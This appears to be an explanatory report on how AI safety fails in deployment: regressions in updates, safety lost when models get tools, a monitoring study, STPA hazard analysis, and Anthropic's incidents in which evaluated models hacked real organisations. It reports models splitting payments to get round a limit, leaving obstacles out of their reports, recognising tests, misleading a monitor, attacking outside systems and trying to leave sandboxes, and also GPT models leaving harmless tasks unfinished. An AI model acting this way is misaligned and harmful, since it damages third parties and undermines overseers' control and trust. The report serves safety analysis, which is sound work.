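The second case involved Claude Code, a programming agent, in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to the product each affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms. The model's weights had not changed. One of the changes was a single line in the system prompt, and the blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) reports that it lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

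Another change was meant to make the product faster. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Willison (2026), the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing that reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

The same bug could damage safety. Suppose the refund assistant works out that a customer's three small requests add up to 250 euros and that it should ask a supervisor. If the software deletes that reasoning before the next message, the assistant may judge the third request on its own and pay it. A test run in one unbroken session would never trigger the bug.

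### The release that OpenAI cancelled

A release check worked in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), quoted the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

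Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. But it fell short in staying within the scope of what it was authorised to do and in reporting its work to users. It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and staying within scope. This makes sense, because an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will sometimes try to get past one that somebody put there on purpose, such as a missing permission.

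As with GPT-4o, the update had improved something that users want and damaged something else. This time OpenAI had a measurement of the damage and treated it as a reason to stop. That was consistent with its promise after the GPT-4o episode that problems such as deception could block a launch. It is harder to know whether the promise caused the decision, because OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure to be careful. It had by then disclosed that an agent running on its models was responsible for a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

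Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but disagreed about how much credit it deserved. Andrea Baronchelli found it odd to debate the decision at all, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez called the decision great news, but wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli also noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm or how far it fell short of the standard.

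### A loss hidden behind a filter

OpenAI released its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. An early variant had lost a safeguard, and tests of the complete product would not have revealed the loss. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found it. SecureBio asked the model for help evading the screening that catches orders for dangerous DNA. With OpenAI's filters on, the system refused every request. With the biological filters off, the model itself refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused 100%.

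The model's own refusals matter because attackers may get past the filters, or a company may switch the filters off for trusted customers. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. The new variant refused every request in the same test, even with the filters off.

A perfect score on the test that exposed a fault is weaker evidence of a successful repair than it seems. Commenting on GPT-6.1 Astra, Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared doesn't necessarily remove the underlying fault. Evidence that the repair works would have to come from requests the developers had not seen when they made it.

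OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra with a known weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. The decline may have been smaller this time, but outsiders can't tell how large a decline OpenAI will accept.

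The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can pass even if the test measures the right property. Mowshowitz expects this to make scores more misleading, and so reads an unchanged score as a sign that the model's behaviour has worsened.

### How the faults got through

Interactions between changes explain how a fault gets into an update, but not why nobody finds it. Ten changes can produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to test, but if all users receive the same combination, the developer needs to test only that one. OpenAI tested the single combination it released for GPT-4o. Claude Code was harder to test because its changes reached different users at different times. With three changes that each user may or may not have, up to eight versions of the product can be live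 at once.

The lack of a sycophancy test was the most damaging gap in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI's staff had foreseen sycophancy, so the company can't fairly defend the gap, as it could for an unforeseen fault, by arguing that evaluations will never catch everything and that real use helps to reveal subtle problems. A simple test would have been to ask the model questions twice, with the user insisting on a wrong answer the second time, and count how often it gave in. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

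More tests would not have helped if the fault had raised the score on all of them. A thousand more users pressing thumbs-up would only have made OpenAI more confident in the flattering model. Developers can protect against this by adding a separate measure that the fault cannot improve, and by blocking a release that does badly on that measure alone. If the results had been averaged into a single score, GPT-6.1 Astra's gains in persistence could have offset its losses in honesty.

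Changes to code, defaults and prompts are harder to check because there are so many of them. A full safety evaluation takes weeks (SecureBio's took almost three), and nobody can spend that long on every edit. Skipping the evaluation is usually harmless, so it is easy to keep doing it. A short automatic test of the complete system would be a reasonable compromise. In Grok's case, the test could have given the system a few dozen hateful threads and checked its replies.

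These cases are a poor guide to how often harmful updates pass their tests, because they include only faults that somebody noticed and a company chose to explain. Praise for Hitler and flattery are also unusually easy to notice. An update that made a model slightly worse at spotting a suicidal user might never produce enough complaints for anyone to investigate.

### Staged roll-out, regression tests and rollback

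Software companies have three standard protections against bad updates. In a staged roll-out, the company gives an update to a small share of users and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. A regression test repeats an earlier test on the new version and compares the results. Rollback restores the previous version. The table gives a judgement of what each could have done in these cases.

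| Update | Staged roll-out | Regression test | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fewer people exposed, but user ratings would still have favoured the update | Would probably have caught it, if OpenAI had had a test for sycophancy | Ended the problem, about 24 hours after it began |
| Grok | Would probably have caught it, because the posts were public and extreme | Would probably have caught it, if run on the complete system after the code change | Could have spared xAI from switching the chatbot off |
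| Claude Code | Little help while three changes overlapped | Might have caught the prompt line that lowered a score by 3% | Difficult until engineers knew which changes to reverse |
| Early GPT-6.2 Astra | Unlikely to catch it, because filters blocked the requests | Caught it, with the filters off | Not needed, because the variant was never released |

A staged roll-out limits harm even when nobody understands the fault. If OpenAI had given the new GPT-4o to only 1% of its users over that weekend, about 99% would have avoided the fault. How much the company learns depends on which users get the model first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited that model to businesses, so that they could fix their security weaknesses before others got access. This was sensible for a model that can find unknown security flaws, but people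 using a chatbot at work are unlikely to discover that it flatters lonely people.

Regression tests work best against known faults. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rechecked old jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. On its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, the new model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests that compare each release only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If a company allows each release to score one percentage point lower than the last, the score can fall ten points over ten releases without any of them failing a test. Comparing every release with a fixed older version as well would reveal the decline.

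A company also has to decide which changes are big enough to test and explain. After GPT-4o, OpenAI concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch. Its *Deployment safety* page now lists separate documents for some modest updates, including the October 2026 versions of two smaller GPT-6 models.

Rollback is the only one of the three that helps after everyone has the update, but it takes preparation. The company has to keep the old version ready to run, know which change to reverse, and have a stopgap for the hours in between, as OpenAI did with its edit to the system prompt. Rollback also cannot take back advice a user has followed or a refund an agent has paid. Old versions carry risks too. The instructions that caused Grok's posts were ones xAI had retired, so a company that keeps retired instructions for emergencies should make sure an unrelated change cannot switch them back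 on.

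## Does safety carry over when an AI is joined to other software?

Safety often fails to carry over. In 2026 several research teams gave models the same harmful requests in a chat window and with tools attached. With tools, many models carried out requests that they had refused in chat, though some of the newest commercial models lost little or no safety. The same general problem wrecked the Mars Polar Lander, whose parts each met their requirements but were unsafe together.

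### A rocket and a test car

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's movements and sent the measurements to the main flight computer. One of its functions aligned the instruments before launch. The function had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds so that Ariane 4 could restart its countdown quickly after a last-moment stop. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the function to keep running. The board presumed that engineers had left this unchanged because they thought it unwise to alter software that worked.

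The function calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a wide margin. The value based on horizontal speed was one of those three, and it overflowed because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4.

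The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from broken hardware and a backup can take over. The backup ran the same software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main unit then sent a diagnostic pattern. The flight computer processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

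The supplier of the unit had followed its specification. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software stand-ins. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 data would have exposed the fault, and that makers of critical devices should have to declare the limits within which the devices work.

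A component's good record in one system can also mislead regulators about its safety in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing cited a subsystem's performance in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

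Uber removed a safeguard when it joined its own experimental driving system to a Volvo. On 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The standard Volvo could warn of a collision and brake by itself, but Uber had switched both functions off. According to the transport news site Streetsblog, Uber said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that the car's automatic braking was incompatible with Uber's system. This is plausible, because two computers controlling the same brakes can issue conflicting commands.

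Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Once a collision was imminent, the system was designed not to brake hard to soften the impact. It left that to the operator, who was looking towards her phone until about a second before the crash. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), America's transport accident investigators, the NTSB, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. They also found that switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

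Tempe is a less pure example than Ariane 5, because Uber's system was itself faulty and misjudged the pedestrian. But anyone who relied on the Volvo's safety features would have been mistaken, because they were unavailable while Uber's system was driving. Uber changed this after the crash, so the incompatibility was not permanent.

### The same model in chat and with tools

Developers who test a model in chat and then build an agent from it assume that the model will also refuse to do what it refused to help with. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in matching versions, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools that could, for example, transfer money or change a student's grade. For the harmful requests a model had refused in chat, the team used code to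 check whether the same request led to a forbidden action when the model had tools.

Given tools and ordinary instructions, AI models took a forbidden action on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its behavior with tools. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-14B both refused about three-quarters of harmful requests in chat, but with tools Llama took a forbidden action on 23% of the requests it had refused and Qwen on 52%. Command R 7B had the best result, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions cut Gemma's rate of forbidden actions from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

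The tool versions in that experiment also mentioned the tools by name, so the wording changed along with the software. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept each harmful request the same and changed only the surrounding instructions and tools, in steps. By the last step, the refusal rates of all eight models had fallen, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The table shows the rates for five of them.

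| Model | Chat | Instructions for an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Refusals fell when the model was shown the tools, even though it was still instructed to answer in words. The team also changed its scoring at that step, from a trained judge that read the answers to a program that looked for tool calls, so the size of this drop is less certain than the overall pattern.

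Signs that a request was harmful remained easy to detect inside the models, but the models needed a stronger signal to refuse when tools were present. This resembles one explanation for the damage done by fine-tuning, in which the model still detects harm but no longer acts on it. That probably doesn't fully explain the effect of tools. When Gupta and colleagues restored the weakened refusal signal to its level in chat, this removed at most about a third of the unsafe calls in four of their five models, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether.

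In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) report the experiment closest to the refund assistant. They gave two models a rule against transferring more than $1,000 at once or splitting a payment to get round the limit. Without a payment tool, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rule. With the tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer vaguely, for example as an internal correction. In one example, the model without the tool refused to move $2,000 because of the limit, while the model with the tool made two transfers of $1,000. The comparison is slightly biased against the model with the tool, because a model without tools has fewer ways to break a rule about payments, and both models tested are old.

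Newer models do better, though the results depend on the software around them. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models in five agent programs for scientists, using 50 harmful chemistry requests without any tricks. A request counted as a failure if at least one of three answers was harmful. The table shows how many percentage points each program added to the failure rate of the model alone.

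| Agent program | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With 50 requests, a change of two points is a single request, so small changes mean very little, but some changes were much larger. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's failure rate from 2% to 72% without any change to the model's weights, while STELLA left it at 2%. No program made GPT-6-Luna worse on direct requests, but against an attacker who kept rephrasing the request, its failure rate rose from 2% when the model ran alone to between 8% and 30% inside the five programs.

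*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar division between models in robotics. It gave six models 11 tasks in which the instruction was harmless but the scene was dangerous, such as putting down a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The settings ranged from chat, where the models said what a robot should do, to direct control of a simulated robot arm. The share of unsafe actions was 14% in chat and 47% with the arm. The whole increase came from three models with publicly downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 and two GPT models showed no measurable increase.

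In 73% of the unsafe cases, the models' output pointed out the danger before they acted. In one case, DeepSeek's plan was to mix bleach with hydrochloric acid and mention the chlorine gas in its report afterwards. Alt suggests that developers' safety training covers conversation much better than control of machines, and that the makers of the steadier models may have trained them more broadly. If so, developers can reduce the loss of safety. The two GPT models had low rates of unsafe behavior but were excessively cautious, leaving 20% and 28% of the harmless robot tasks unfinished.

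### Harmless steps that add up

Tools also let an agent cause harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. For example, an agent's job may include reading customers' emails and sending summaries to people outside the company, but doing both can leak private data. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied such sequences in 357 runs of 40 simulated office and computing tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the agent.

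They recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could still be undone. Fixed rules turned each combination into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. From the runs they estimated the chance of moving from each level to another in one step. An agent at the mild level had a 74% chance of staying there, a 13% chance of rising to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of the mild level is therefore

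> 0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

It reaches 46% within five steps. Over an unlimited number of steps it reaches 100%, but only because the risk level in this model can rise but never fall. Real agents take a limited number of steps because they stop when they finish their tasks.

The type of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 4 of 90 in system administration and 2 of 67 in debugging. The figure for research and communication is almost certainly too high, because the rules were based on which tools the agent used and not on what it wrote. An agent that removed every private detail before sending an email could still count as having leaked data.

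Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a monitor that used the accumulated risk level. It caught 94.7% of the violating runs and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the others. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms in 38.2%. The comparison favoured the monitor, because the same rules defined both its risk levels and the violations it had to predict. Still, a model that is shown only an outgoing email cannot take into account that the agent read confidential files three steps earlier.

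### Whether a model can be safe at all

Some researchers conclude that calling a model safe is a mistake. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety can be understood only at the level of a whole system, including its users and the organisation that runs it. Kroll and colleagues accept that a model needs good test results, but argue that these do not establish safety, since accidents can happen when no component has failed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also consider safety a property of the system.

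In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider it intractable to make opaque models reliably follow human intentions. They urge engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and instead to treat the model as an untrusted part, check its actions from outside, and design the system so that no single failure causes an accident.

Their best argument is that a model can lack facts that better training would not supply. A model asked to write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice has no way to check whether the sender is owed any money. The refund assistant cannot detect that a colleague has already repaid a customer unless somebody connects it to a record of that payment.

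The opposing view is that a model must still behave well when the other layers fail, because eventually they will. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which refused almost nothing without its filters, did not meet that standard. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found in *Mind the GAP* that a model may also rely on the layers around it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four secret passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the request, but an agent without them would have handed over the secrets. Neither the model nor the controls provide much protection if engineers loosen the controls because they trust the model and the model is less cautious because the controls are there.

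But the same study also found that, across six models, software that blocked forbidden actions and hid private data reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points under ordinary instructions. The models attempted forbidden actions about as often as before, so the improvement came from the software alone.

External checks also need a rule to enforce. A program can check whether a refund exceeds 100 euros, but it cannot easily decide whether a customer's story justifies the refund. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct behavior is hard to specify for general-purpose agents, and that checking them is likely to involve more AI. The system's safety then depends partly on how well another model behaves.

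The system side is right that a safety claim has to cover the software around a model, because GPT-5.2's results with DrugAgent and STELLA make a claim about the model alone very hard to defend. But the advice to stop aligning models goes too far. Alt's simulator used the same robot, tasks and software for every model, yet the two GPT models acted unsafely in at most 10% of cases and the three downloadable ones in 80% or more. A shop choosing a model for its agent should care a great deal about that difference. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call internal tuning "welcome and necessary", so the practical disagreement is mostly about where developers and regulators should put their effort.

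### Leveson's hazard analysis

Leveson's method for finding dangerous interactions before they cause harm is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses that people want to avoid, such as death or stolen money. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss and turn each hazard into a constraint on the whole system.

Next they draw the control loop. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. Dobbe says a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe it, and an adequate model of it. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the process model doesn't match the process. On Ariane 5, for example, the flight computer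 steered using a model built from diagnostic data.

The analysts then check each action the controller can perform for four kinds of unsafe control action. The controller may fail to act when safety requires it, do something unsafe, act at the wrong time, or stop an action too soon or too late. At Tempe the missing action was hard braking, which Uber's system left to the operator.

Finally, they look for causes by tracing the control loop. Feedback may arrive late or not at all, a command may not take effect, or two controllers may act on the same process without information about each other. Because the analysis does not start from a broken part, it can find accidents in which every part works.

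### A second payment tool

Suppose the shop with the refund assistant adds a second payment tool, for phone wallets. The new tool has its own limit check, also set at 100 euros. The shop tests the assistant with each tool separately and finds no fault. Then a customer returns goods worth 180 euros, having paid 90 by card and 90 by wallet. The assistant refunds each half to the payment method used, as most shops would. Each refund is below the 100-euro limit, so both go through, and the shop pays out 180 euros without anyone's approval.

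An analyst using STPA would start with two losses: the shop pays money it doesn't owe, or a customer never receives money they are owed. One hazard is that the shop can pay out more than 100 euros on one order without approval. The original rule applied to a "refund" above 100 euros, a term that became ambiguous when a second tool was added. The new constraint has to limit the total for each order across all tools.

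In the control loop, the assistant is the controller and the customer's order is the process. The assistant can pay by card, pay by wallet or ask a supervisor. Its feedback is the order record and the confirmations from the two services. Suppose the card service confirms at once and the wallet service takes ten minutes. An analyst who goes through the four kinds of unsafe action will find at least these cases.

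| Unsafe control action | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to act | The assistant refunds 180 euros without asking a supervisor | Each limit check sees only its own 90 euros |
| Doing something unsafe | It refunds by card an order that a colleague has already refunded by wallet | The order record lists only card refunds |
| Acting at the wrong time | It repeats a 60-euro wallet refund by card before the first one is confirmed | It takes the ten-minute silence for a failed payment |
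| Stopping too soon | It pays the card half of an 80-euro refund and closes the case | The card service reports "refund complete" |

The shop could deal with most of this by keeping a single record for each order, making both tools enter a payment there before sending it, and checking the total instead of the separate amounts. The record would also show any payment still awaiting confirmation. The shop could also keep the case open until the amount paid matched the amount owed. None of these measures requires a better-behaved model, although the assistant or a supervisor still has to judge whether the customer deserves a refund.

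STPA does not show how often the assistant would make each mistake, so the shop would still need to test the assistant with both tools connected. The analysis also covers only connections that people know about, so it would miss a test machine accidentally left connected to the internet. The shop has to repeat the analysis whenever it adds a tool, and the work can grow quickly, because ten tools make 45 pairs that might interfere with each other. The shared record makes this easier, since each new tool has to work correctly with the record rather than with every other tool.

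## How can operators' mistakes undo a safe design?

Operators can undo a safe design by making one of its assumptions false, often without noticing. In 2026 Anthropic tested its models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards off, on machines it believed were cut off from the internet. Some of the machines were connected, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic at first described this mainly as an error in running the tests, but six weeks later concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

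### Slips, mistakes and latent errors

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason separated errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself. In a slip, the person has the right plan but does something else, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they do what they intended, but the plan is wrong. The administrator in the refund example made a mistake by lending the assistant a staff login, which worked as intended but could also approve refunds.

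Slips and mistakes need different remedies. An "Are you sure?" prompt may stop somebody who has typed the wrong number, but it does little against a mistake, because the person believes the action is right. People also tend to notice their own slips, since the result doesn't look like what they meant, whereas a mistake can look like success until something else goes wrong.

Reason also distinguished errors by when they do harm. An active error has its effect almost at once, as when a driver turns the wrong way. A latent error does no harm until a later event exposes it, and it can begin as a slip, a lapse or a mistake. When the tester forgot to reset the refund limit after a trial, the shop would lose nothing until a customer asked for a large refund, perhaps months later. Reason considered latent errors the greater threat to complex systems and traced them mostly to people far from the controls,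 such as designers, managers and maintenance staff.

### Anthropic's connected test machines

Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, because the purpose was to measure what they could do. The models were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did have access, and neither company knew.

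Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI disclosed an accident of its own, the attack on Hugging Face, on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its records for anything similar. Among 141,006 test runs it found three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. It had managed to contact two of the organisations by the time it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

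In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

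| Model | What led it out of the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not abandon the task | Took over an outside organisation's machine and read one person's data | It used up its budget of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Copied user data and, in the worst run, deleted an account | It lost access |
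| Internal research model | Its practice machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise referred to a public software library | Published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

The open connection was a latent error that did no harm in nearly all the runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In three of the four cases, something else also had to go wrong. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company name does not belong to a real business, but it missed a little-known website. The research model's practice machine was set to run for 24 hours, although the runs in these incidents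 lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. Each of these faults would probably only have wasted a run if the machine had been sealed, but with the connection open, they gave the model a reason to look elsewhere.

It is hard to tell whether the open connection began as a slip (an engineer meant to close it and forgot) or a mistake (the engineer thought Anthropic wanted it open). A checklist might have prevented a slip, but an engineer who thought the connection should be open would have ticked the box and left it open. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests a mistake, as does Irregular's promise to agree each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers.

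Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. Leveson and Dobbe would count these working conditions as part of the cause.

Experts quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) disagree about how basic the failure was. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers keeping a test off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company also tests models before release, suspects that the field needs new best practices. They may be talking about different parts of the problem. Noticing a real attack in the logs is harder than closing a connection, because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of intended attacks.

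### One assumption behind several safeguards

According to Semafor, models from Meta and OpenAI also broke into outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. A developer that had carefully checked its own models and procedures would still have depended on Irregular's set-up.

Something similar happened in Anthropic's tests, where one mistaken belief, that the machines were isolated, weakened several safeguards (a common-cause failure). The belief justified running the models without filters, and it made close monitoring seem less urgent, since an exercise with only fictional targets looks harmless. It also led Anthropic to tell the models that they had no internet access. This made real systems look like part of the exercise, which weakened the main safeguard left, the models' own caution. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely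 relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic later replayed the records of the first three incidents through the filters on its released models, and the filters would have blocked all three. But it could not simply have left them on, because the test's instructions describe a hacking exercise and triggered the filters before the model had done anything. Testers have to switch off such filters to measure a model's full hacking ability, so the isolation has to work.

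The false belief also affected a monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour after the fact. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through it, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated this as true. When the model's written reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

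Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody opens a connection, the old wording becomes false and misleads the model, but the instruction not to access the internet still applies.

### How Anthropic changed its judgement

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It had some good reasons for this view. The models had received false information and kept to their assigned task, and the newest of them had stopped when it recognised a real company. On 31 August Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two problems in the models' behaviour. Its September assessment examined those problems in detail and called them biased reasoning, meaning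 that a model interprets evidence in ways that favour carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic also admitted that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based on what Claude had written. To avoid relying only on the model's own account, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the real internet, but it rarely did so while working on the task.

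The researchers then restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. This is the best evidence that the misleading instructions were not solely to blame, because making the model doubt them did not make it act outside the exercise less often. When the researchers added an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

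The research model's decision to stop, which in July gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models respond better, also looks less reassuring now. When the researchers reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other runs, so this doesn't show how often it would have carried on to the end.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but took the matching name and reachable site as evidence that it had permission to attack. In reruns from the original record, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, mostly limited to reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The operator had not originally specified which systems were off limits, so a better prompt might well have prevented the harm in this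 incident.

Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing in its context, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An operator who states the limits only at the start of a 30-hour run should not rely on the model to follow them near the end.

Anthropic did these analyses itself and used other AI models to classify many of the answers. Its agreement with METR provides for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. A separate METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, does not settle the matter, because it drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

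### A replication

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions. One was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going beyond its stated limits. Another gave the model ordinary tasks, such as software and data engineering, that it could finish only by probing or crossing the edge of its sandbox, the closed-off environment it runs in. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in the hacking exercise, or tried to leave the sandbox.

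| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
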